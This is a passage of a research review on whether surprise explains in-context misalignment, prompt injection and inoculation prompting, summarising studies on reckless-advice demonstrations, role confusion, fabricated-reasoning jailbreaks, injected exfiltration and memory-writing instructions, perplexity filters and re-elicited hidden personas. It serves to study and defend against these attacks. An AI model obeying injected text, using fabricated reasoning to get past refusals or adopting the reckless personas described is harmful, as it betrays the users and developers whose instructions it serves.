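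Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran a more controlled experiment, mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's answers to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and people who didn't know which condition each answer came from checked a sample.

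With the financial demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% for the documents. For extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. The effect barely shrank when the researchers left out every question about money, danger, health or crime. The human raters found similar differences.

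Not all models are susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. Those three models gave only 32 answers per condition, so their true rates could still be several percent. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples.

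### The same advice in different settings

Liu and colleagues also presented one set of financial advice in several other ways.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Assistant's answers to earlier questions | 37.5% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |
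| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |

The request to continue produced no misaligned answers when the advice was harmless. The broad change therefore required both harmful advice and a prompt that presented it as behaviour to continue.

Some of these presentations also change how surprising the advice is. A model that has just read the label "bad examples" should expect bad advice, so the advice causes less prediction error. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave models a conversation history in which the assistant had given the reckless advice, and put the request to continue in the user's final message. The request came after the advice, so it couldn't affect the advice's surprisal, but with the financial history it still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.8% to 52.4% in Gemini and from 0% to 35.2% in Grok.

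Surprise may still have been necessary, but the same surprising text had very different effects depending on the task that followed. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain this, since a model asked to continue harmful behaviour will behave harmfully if it complies. The source of the text also mattered for Grok. When the same advice came from a software tool instead of the assistant, the request still worked on Gemini (44.8%) but hardly at all on Grok (1.0%).

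### Testing the four views

When the demonstrations contain reckless advice, the error-driven view predicts that the largest effect will come from the advice to which the model assigned the lowest probability as an assistant's reply. The evidence-weighing view predicts that it will come from the advice that best distinguishes a reckless character from a careful one. The retrieval view predicts that the demonstrations will mainly affect answers to similar questions, and the discounting view predicts that the most implausible advice will fail to change the model's behaviour.

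Liu and colleagues' results count against copying by topic, because questions on unrelated subjects were affected almost as much as the rest. But in fine-tuned models, similarity matters a lot. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 questions were to the harmful training data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

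Li and colleagues saw no such trend when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. Demonstrations could work like either the training data or the persona prompt, and nobody seems to have tested which. The unrelated questions in Liu and colleagues' experiment could still have resembled the demonstrations in form, since many also invited personal advice or opinions.

Some evidence supports discounting. In a test with a single set of financial examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 40.6% of the time with two examples but 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. Under a delta rule, extra examples should raise the rate by less and less, not lower it. But the longer prompts also contained different examples, so their content could have caused the fall.

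A well-developed version of the evidence-weighing view comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) explains that harmful training data are then evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. A few examples of reckless advice in a prompt could provide the same kind of evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, describing a reckless persona without giving examples led to misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations in the same test. The examples may therefore work by implying such a description.

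Activity inside models also provides some evidence for such characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity that it calls a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and jailbreak prompts that tried to redefine the assistant's character activated it strongly. However, the main finding of *Story Imprinting* is that models fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters picked up some of those characters' traits. A strict Bayesian account does not easily explain this, because such stories are not direct evidence about the assistant. Simple association between similar characters might explain it better.

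### Harmless facts about harmful people

Experiments with biographical facts come closest to separating the effect of surprise from the effect of what an example reveals. A chatbot's claim to have been born in a certain town is surprising whether the town is a tyrant's birthplace or a composer's. Kim, Berczi and Ududec placed harmless facts about nine figures in the prompts of thirteen models. The models usually needed 3 to 10 facts to adopt the figure's identity more than half the time. Harmless figures produced almost no misalignment even when the models fully adopted them, while harmful figures produced misalignment rates of up to 80% on unrelated questions.

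So demonstrations can be surprising and change a model's apparent identity without making it misaligned. Surprise may still matter, though. The experiment varied the figure and the number of facts, and a fairer test would compare more and less surprising facts about the same figure.

Berczi and colleagues found that facts about Hitler lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average alignment score on five unrelated questions from about 92 to 53 out of 100. But lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, taken from earlier fine-tuning experiments, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that examples work only if they point to a coherent character that the model already knows well from pre-training. The effect also depended on the character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona more than Llama did, but a single example made it answer as the villainous version of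 the Terminator 44% of the time.

The models' stated reasoning also suggests that they adopt characters. Afonin and colleagues had models write out their reasoning and found that in about two thirds of the misaligned cases, the model justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona. In a comment on the biographical experiments, Berczi describes the effect as largely role-play, in which models recognise that the user wants a persona and try to work out which one. A model's account of its reasons may not match what caused its answer, so this is only moderate evidence.

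If a model is playing a role, the change may also be shallow. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues separately measured how fully models adopted a persona's voice and how much their behaviour changed on questions involving values. In most cases, the models adopted the voice but their values changed little. An experiment that measured only the voice could therefore greatly overstate the demonstrations' effect.

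### Surprisal nobody measured

No study of broad misalignment from demonstrations appears to have measured how surprising the demonstrations were. Bigelow and colleagues did test some traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. Some of these traits became more probable faster than the unpopular personas did, or levelled off sooner. We would expect the opposite if more surprising examples always had more effect, but the comparison involves different traits.

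Existing data from Liu and colleagues' experiment could provide a first test. The gap between demonstrations and documents ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points across the ten sets of financial examples. If the sets with the highest surprisal had the largest effects, that would be a reason to look further. But ten sets is a small sample, and even a strong correlation would not show that surprise caused the effects.

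### Why surprise and evidence go together

A harmful answer is unlikely from a safety-trained model, and it is also very informative about the speaker. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the speaker being a careful assistant and 1% to it being a reckless one. The careful assistant would give a certain piece of reckless advice 0.1% of the time, and the reckless one 10% of the time. The advice therefore has an overall probability of about 0.2%, which is a surprisal of about 9 bits. Its likelihood ratio is 100, so seeing it raises the probability of the reckless speaker from 1% to about 50%.

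Safety training can increase both the surprisal and the likelihood ratio. If it makes the careful assistant ten times less likely to give the advice, the surprisal rises to 9.8 bits and the likelihood ratio to 1,000. Any text that is strong evidence for an unlikely speaker must also be surprising. If a text is 100 times as probable from the reckless speaker, its probability from the careful one is at most 1%, so its overall probability can't be more than about 2%. The evidence-weighing view would therefore also predict a correlation between surprisal and influence.

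Remedies for emergent misalignment in fine-tuning have the same problem. The broad misalignment largely disappears if the training data present the insecure code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains. This makes the code less surprising, but it also gives the speaker an innocent reason for writing it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect from a training instruction that describes the assistant as malicious. The models became much less misaligned in general but still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. If the instruction had worked only by reducing prediction error, the narrow behaviour should have weakened too, so this somewhat favours evidence-weighing. Training with such an instruction can also leave a hidden trigger. In one test in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), misalignment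 rose to 13% when the prompt contained the instruction from training.

### A test with writing styles

An experiment with harmless writing styles could separate surprise from evidence. The unlikely character could be an old sailor instead of a reckless adviser. Researchers would collect short answers to everyday questions, each containing one target word. They would run each answer through an open model twice, once after a description of an ordinary assistant and once after a description of the sailor. The word's probabilities in the two runs would give its surprisal and its likelihood ratio. The researchers could then use these measures to choose three kinds of words.

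| Kind of word | Probability from the assistant | Probability from the sailor | Surprisal | Evidence for the sailor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, slightly nautical | 40% | 80% | 1.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Rare, slightly nautical | 1% | 2% | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Rare, neutral | 1% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

After seeing a few demonstrations with answers of one kind, the model would choose between two ways to spend a free afternoon, one of which would appeal more to a sailor. Neither option would share any words with the demonstrations, so copying words from them couldn't favour either option. The researchers would measure how much the demonstrations changed the log-odds of the model choosing the sailor's option.

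The common and rare nautical words provide equal evidence, so a model that weighs evidence should respond equally to both. The prediction error is 0.60 for the common words and 0.99 for the rare ones, so an error-driven model should respond about 1.65 times as strongly to the rare ones, if the change spreads to other questions at all. A model that discounts odd text should respond less to the rare ones. The rare nautical words and the other rare words are equally surprising, but only the nautical ones should lead a model that weighs evidence to choose as a sailor would.

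The researchers should also measure how often the model reuses the demonstrated words. If the model picked up rare words more easily but became no more like a sailor, surprise would strengthen imitation without changing the model's character much.

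## Whether surprise explains prompt injection

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and a line in the page tells readers to write any summary in rhyme. If the model replies in verse, it has followed a prompt injection, though a harmless one. Many-shot jailbreaks and adversarial demonstrations usually need several examples to establish a behaviour. Here one sentence may be enough, because the model can already rhyme. The outcome depends on whether the model treats that sentence as an instruction with authority or as part of the text it has to summarise.

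Chat models receive their input in labelled parts, called roles. The system and developer roles contain standing instructions from the companies that provide the model or build on it. The user role contains the user's messages, and the tool role contains whatever the model retrieves, such as web pages and emails. Developers train models to rank instructions by role. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's ranking with sets of acceptable responses:

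Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that fit the instructions of role i. The roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user and tool. Each role can narrow the set of responses allowed by the roles above it, but instructions that conflict with that set have no effect.

Read literally, this rule lets the model follow a web page's instruction to write the summary in rhyme, because a rhyming summary is still a summary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a model may use text from a tool but should never obey it. The difference matters because users rarely spell out what they don't want. Someone who asks for a summary of their emails won't add that the model mustn't forward them to a stranger. Under the first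 rule, the model has to work out that an injected instruction to forward the emails conflicts with the request.

### Opposite predictions about surprise

In an article about tomatoes, a sentence about rhyming summaries is unexpected. On the error-driven view, it should therefore influence the model more than the sentences around it, and surprise might also draw the model's attention to it. But on the discounting view, the same oddity could show that the sentence doesn't belong on the page. An instruction to include the planting dates would be less surprising, and the model might follow it because it sounds like something the user would want.

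Both effects could occur if the model must first register the sentence as a possible instruction and then accept it as legitimate. Suppose the model registers the request for rhyme 90% of the time and accepts it in 10% of those cases, so it complies 9% of the time. If it registers the request for planting dates only 50% of the time but accepts it in 40% of those cases, it complies 20% of the time. Surprise would then make the model more likely to register a request but less likely to accept it, and an experiment that only counts successful injections couldn't separate these two effects.

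A model that weighs evidence would compare the probability that a user would write the sentence with the probability that it would appear on a web page. Suppose a request for rhyme has a probability of 1 in 1,000 from a user and 1 in a million on the page. If the role labels put the odds that the user wrote it at 1 to 10,000, the sentence raises them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. If the model gives the labels less weight and starts at 1 to 100, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The sentence has a surprisal of 19.8 bits in the first case and 16.5 in the second, so the model is far more likely to comply when the sentence is less surprising.

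### Attention to the injected text

*Attention Tracker* (2024) found that when the data contained an injected instruction, certain attention heads shifted the last token's attention sharply away from the user's original instruction and towards the injected one. *Heads of Security* (2026) builds a defence on this effect, with learned gates that limit how the heads attend to untrusted text.

The shift doesn't show that surprise caused it. On the retrieval view, a head that finds instructions would shift to an expected instruction as readily as to an unexpected one.

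Attention also only partly predicts what the model will do. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (2026) examined injections in students' answers. In one case, average attention to the marking rubric fell by about 0.001 when the answer contained an injection, five times the fall elsewhere, and the injected text received more attention than the rubric. Adding a warning to the prompt partly restored normal grading. All three warnings the researchers compared reduced attention to the injection, but some worked much better than others, and the warnings that drew more attention weren't always more effective. The researchers attribute the best warning's advantage to its position and framing.

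### Who seems to be speaking

The strongest predictor of an injection's success in these studies is how closely the injected text resembles the words of someone the model is supposed to obey. Ye and colleagues measured this resemblance with probes, simple classifiers that identify a property of the text from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text placed in each of five roles, including one for the model's own reasoning, so the probes could learn only how the role labels affected that activity.

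In a conversation about gardening, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when Ye and colleagues labelled the entire conversation as user text. The style of the text had nearly the same effect on the model's internal activity as the label did, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. Across four open models, the probes gave text written in the style of a user a 76% to 88% probability of being user text even when it was inside the tool role. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

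How strongly an instruction registered as user text also predicted which injections would work. In 1,000 attempts, an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send out a private file. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions attributed it to the user. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the instruction registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the role named in the surrounding text.

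A declaration that the user is about to speak probably makes the instruction that follows less surprising. If so, attempts succeeded more often when the instruction was less surprising. But the declaration itself would be surprising on an ordinary web page, and the study doesn't report surprisal for the declaration or the instruction. Since the probes require access to a model's internal activity, researchers could also calculate surprisal for the same attempts and check whether it predicts anything that role confusion doesn't.

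Ye and colleagues came closer to varying surprise in another experiment. They added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests, imitating the way the target model reasons. This worked on 17% to 52% of requests in three GPT-5 models and on more than 80% in three other OpenAI models, all of which had resisted standard jailbreaks almost perfectly. They then changed the content and the style of the reasoning separately.

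| Fabricated reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plausible justification | 63% |
| Absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt | 60% |
| Original style | 61% |
| Same argument in a different style | 10% |

An absurd justification should be more surprising than a plausible one, but it neither helped the attack nor exposed it. Style made a difference of 51 percentage points, probably in the opposite direction to what the error-driven view predicts, since G. and Lindsey's results suggest that text in a model's own style is more predictable to that model.

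A signal that a probe can detect may not control what the model does next. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals affect behaviour by editing the internal activity of agents under attack. Edits at the injected text or just before the agent's next action reduced the attacks' success, while edits at random positions had little effect. In longer tasks, editing a single position was less effective in later layers, but editing the whole injected passage or repeating the edit still worked. So the model's representation of an injection affects its actions, but the probe's reading alone doesn't show where or when.

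*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3 4B, a small open model. In a pilot test, the model complied with 44 of 60 injections presented as part of a support ticket. When the researchers replaced its activity in one layer with activity derived from instructions it had resisted, it refused in 95.5% of those 44 cases, even though the text, and therefore its surprisal, hadn't changed.

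### Wording, position and relevance

Some of the largest differences in success come simply from how the injected request is worded. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether injected text could make an agent store something in its long-term memory, using five kinds of wording in four structures. The structure around the request mattered far less than the wording. On Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, explicit requests and urgent commands succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, while indirect or minimal wording succeeded less than 10% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the explicit and urgent versions succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, and the indirect and minimal ones never succeeded.

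An explicit command is probably more surprising in a document than a passing hint, so this result could support the error-driven view. But a command also makes the requested action much clearer, and it looks more like a user's text because people usually give commands to an assistant.

Position matters in at least two ways, the first being where the text sits on a page. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) placed injections in different sections of personal profiles on a test website. When the user's request directed an agent to the "About" section, the success rate of injections there rose from 52% to 59%. Directing agents to other sections generally lowered the success rate slightly. Nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick were in the "About" section. Free text about a person can contain almost anything, so an instruction may seem less out of place there than in a list of dates,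 but the benchmark didn't test this explanation.

A token's position in the whole prompt also affects its apparent authority. Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less strongly the model's internal activity represented it as system text, and adding system labels made no difference. This may explain why long system prompts become somewhat less effective.

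Varying how relevant the harmful action is to the user's task would best separate the opposed predictions, but the largest recent study held relevance roughly constant. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which participants tried to make agents take harmful actions. Every action was close to what the agent was already doing. For example, an agent sorting emails might mark a message about an important deadline as read. The researchers left the effect of less relevant actions for later work.

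The competition shows that strange injections can succeed. Its most widely effective family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation, which an agent would be unlikely to expect in an email. These 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. However, Dziemian and colleagues identified the family by looking only at successful attacks, so we can't tell from it how many equally strange attacks failed.

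None of these studies appears to report how an injection's perplexity (the exponential of its average surprisal per token) relates to its success. This is the most important missing measurement for a theory of influence based on surprise. Some proposed filters already use perplexity to detect attacks.

### Training models to rank instructions

Models often fail to follow the ranking of roles. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites other research in which a claim of expertise was enough to override the ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give more internal weight to the lower-ranked request.

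Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to better follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. They gave it simple rules from a higher role, such as to include a certain word or keep a PIN secret. Another model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised them after seeing its responses. A short program checked each answer, so the rewards didn't depend on a judge's opinion. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to keep the model from refusing everything.

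Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also scored nearly perfectly on one of OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, though that test used fixed attacks. The training lowered the model's win rate in comparisons of chat answers with OpenAI's older o1 from 71% to 66%, and lowered a measure of users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40. There was no improvement when system and developer instructions conflicted.

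Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly memorise the patterns of known attacks, and that models still don't recognise where text came from. Guo and colleagues report an improvement on unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that their training taught something more general, but this isn't conclusive because new attacks can share patterns with old ones. OpenAI has published the training tasks, so researchers could train an open model on them and use role probes to check whether it still represents commands in tool results as user text. Either way, the training rewards the model for obeying the right role, however surprising the lower-ranked message is.

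### Rates in recent tests

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that produced more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Instructions hidden in third-party data worked more often than direct ones, although such data has the least authority in the ranking of roles.

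The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. If an attack's success depended only on how surprising its text was to each model, this asymmetry would have no obvious explanation.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives rates for several settings. The safeguards in the last column include detectors that inspect retrieved text and, in the browser test, a second check on the agent's actions.

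| Test of Fable 5.1 | Success per attempt | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | not reported |
| Coding, automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of the same attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

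On the fixed attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Success rates against most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because other companies' models may have had different safeguards.

The coding rates also partly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking. All of the stronger coding attacker's successes went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the diverted attacks, though, since the classifier may have diverted the most effective ones. VentureBeat observed of Opus 4.8's own card that other laboratories don't break down their rates by setting. Anthropic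 has since released Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The attack success rate for a single model can differ widely between tests. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the public competition, but a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate in that benchmark rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder than others, so we can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker from the success rate per attempt.

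### How much surprise could explain

Surprise could explain part of the first step, in which an instruction stands out from the text around it, but it explains much less about why the model then obeys. When Ye and colleagues kept a command the same and changed only the text around it, success ranged from 2% to 70%, and the successful versions probably made the command easier to expect. Surprise alone would therefore probably leave most of the differences between successful and failed injections unexplained. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because researchers have measured apparent source, style and wording, but not surprisal.

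The effect of surprise may depend on where a claim seems to come from. In Luo and colleagues' tests, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents, but absurd claims worked almost as well as plausible ones when they looked like the model's own reasoning. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model checks odd claims that seem to come from a document and accepts them when they seem to be its own conclusions.

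## Whether surprise can help detect or prevent manipulation

A developer can calculate the surprisal of web pages, emails or lists of demonstrations before the main model acts on them, and reject any that are too improbable. This could work even if surprise has no effect on the model, as long as attacks are more surprising than ordinary text. A developer could also try to weaken a harmful example by making the model expect it, but this should help only if surprise increases an example's influence.

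### Perplexity filters

Filters of this kind usually measure a text's perplexity and reject the text if it is above some threshold. If four tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 1 and 4 bits, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2², or 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole text can miss a short attack in a long one. Suppose a page has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 are gibberish with 12 bits of surprisal each and the rest average 3 bits. The gibberish raises the page's perplexity only from 8 to about 8.5. A windowed filter, which looks at a few tokens at a time, would find a stretch with a perplexity of 4,096.

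*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both the simple filter and the windowed one at a time when some automated attacks produced strings that no person would write. When the attack was also designed to keep its text probable, almost all attempts passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It adds that such a threshold can raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concludes that perplexity varies too much between inputs for any threshold to be practical on its own.

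Chen and colleagues found that a perplexity filter reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks by only 7 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 4 on Qwen2.5 7B. A small effect is expected, because the demonstrations are ordinary sentences and each one makes the next easier to predict, so a longer attack may well have a lower perplexity than a short one.

Malicious documents can be more predictable than honest ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama 2 7B to calculate the perplexity of passages that a system might retrieve to answer questions. On one set of general questions, the clean passages had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the malicious ones averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. The area under the curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.548 on that set and 0.760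 on a second. On a third set, about finance, filters for high perplexity missed every malicious passage. Language models had written the malicious passages, which probably made them easy for another language model to predict.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is as ordinary writing, but a good detector needs a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is from an attacker with how probable it is from an ordinary author. A chemical formula is improbable in ordinary prose, but an attacker is no more likely to write it than anyone else. A plainly worded instruction to forward someone's emails is fairly probable as English, yet an attacker is far more likely to write it than the author of a recipe is.

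A perplexity filter should remove the most influential text if the error-driven view is right, but if the discounting view is right, it would mostly remove text that the model would have given little weight anyway. Fluent attacks succeed, so a text needn't be improbable to have influence. But attackers write partly to get past filters, so the filters' results are weak evidence about which view is right.

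### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a fairly accurate filter raises mostly false alarms if few documents are malicious. Suppose 1% of 10,000 documents are malicious, and a filter detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 malicious documents and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged documents are malicious. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds that a document is malicious from 1:99 to 18:99.

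| False alarm rate | Documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 90% |

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tests prompt injection detectors. It treats performance at a 1% false alarm rate as the figure that matters for a system that screens everything its tools return. It also notes that choosing the threshold on the same harmless data used for the test makes the detectors look better than they would in real use, where a developer has to choose the threshold in advance.

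Some users would trigger more false alarms than others. A programmer who mostly sends code, or someone writing in an uncommon dialect, might set off a perplexity filter far more than 5% of the time. Sending flagged text to a second check instead of blocking it would reduce the harm to these users. If the second check were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 77% of the documents flagged by both would be malicious, but together they would catch only 81% of attacks. A second perplexity filter wouldn't help much, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

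### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting makes an unwanted trait expected during fine-tuning. Researchers include an instruction in the training examples that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two groups introduced the technique in 2025, in papers with the same main title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards often wrote in capitals but almost never in Spanish. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

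Two further experiments support the idea that the model's expectations matter. In models trained on insecure code, an instruction that described the code as insecure prevented broad misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaws did not. The researchers also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that telling the model during training that it was Bob worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character who writes in capitals.

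Wichers and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on code that cheats on its tests, flattery of users, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxic replies. Before training, they measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour. The instructions that brought it out more strongly were usually better at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

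The fifth case does not fit the surprise explanation well. None of the instructions made the base version of Qwen2 7B cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. An instruction might make cheating code more probable without making the model produce it, so the rate of cheating is only a rough proxy for surprisal. Small changes in wording also mattered, as telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

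### Inoculation as a form of blocking

Inoculation closely resembles Kamin's experiment. The instruction corresponds to the noise, which already predicts the outcome, and an ordinary conversation corresponds to the light. In a delta rule, training without the instruction would eventually give the ordinary conversation a strength of 1. If the instruction already has a strength of 0.9, the error is only 0.1. If both strengths are updated at the same rate, each rises by half the error, so the ordinary conversation ends up with a strength of 0.05.

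By the same arithmetic, an irrelevant sentence should also help if it appears in every training example. It would start with a strength of zero and take half the error, leaving the ordinary conversation with 0.5. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that fixed, arbitrary prompts can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, though not in every experiment. They think part of the benefit of inoculation comes from this effect, which can suppress wanted traits too. Rephrasing the instruction in many ways restored the wanted traits but often brought back some of the unwanted ones.

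Weighing evidence explains the basic result equally well. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as "explaining away", because the model can attribute the trait to the instruction rather than to what its developers want in general. Suppose a trait starts with log-odds of −6 bits, and the training data would raise them to +3. Without inoculation, the model has to learn a change of 9 bits, and then shows the trait 89% of the time. If the instruction adds 8 bits, the model has to learn only 1 more. When the instruction is removed, the log-odds are −5 and the trait appears 3% of the time.

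Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting 5% of its training data to show traits such as overconfidence. Inoculation reduced the traits, as did other methods based on the same principle. A learner that corrects its errors would also need to learn only the small part that remained, so the result can't show which of the two views is right.

In a forum discussion of *Inoculation Prompting*, someone who had worked on the project gave a slightly different explanation: the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data. If 60% of the training answers show a trait and the instructed model would show it 90% of the time, the prediction error is −0.30, and training should make the trait less common. "Less surprise" doesn't capture this, because surprisal doesn't show the direction of the error.

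All of this, including Sun and colleagues' rewriting remedy, is limited to changes to a model's weights. Gradient descent learns from prediction error by design, so it makes sense that a model learns less from expected behaviour during training.

### How suppressed traits return

Inoculated models often still have the trait, and the right prompt can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against a Hitler persona by adding an instruction about role-play to the training data. Models without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time, while most inoculated models did so in 1% of answers or fewer. When the same instruction was added to the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. In some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the original.

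Blocking predicts that the original instruction will still produce the behaviour, just as Kamin's rats still feared the noise. The effect of the opposite instruction is harder to explain by evidence, because a model that had learned "I do this because the instruction asks for it" shouldn't do it when an instruction forbids it. An instruction's similarity to the original seems to matter more than its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived a behaviour more strongly when they produced internal activity closer to that of the original instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word in the instruction, the negated instruction often still brought out misaligned behaviour.

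Dubiński and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that measured surprisal directly. They had five models write false answers to trivia questions and ranked the answers by their surprisal for the model they planned to fine-tune. They then trained on each of the five ranks separately, with an inoculation instruction. When they tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same instruction, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2% after training on the least surprising answers to 8.7% after training on the fourth rank, then fell slightly at the fifth. In Qwen3 32B, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.8%.

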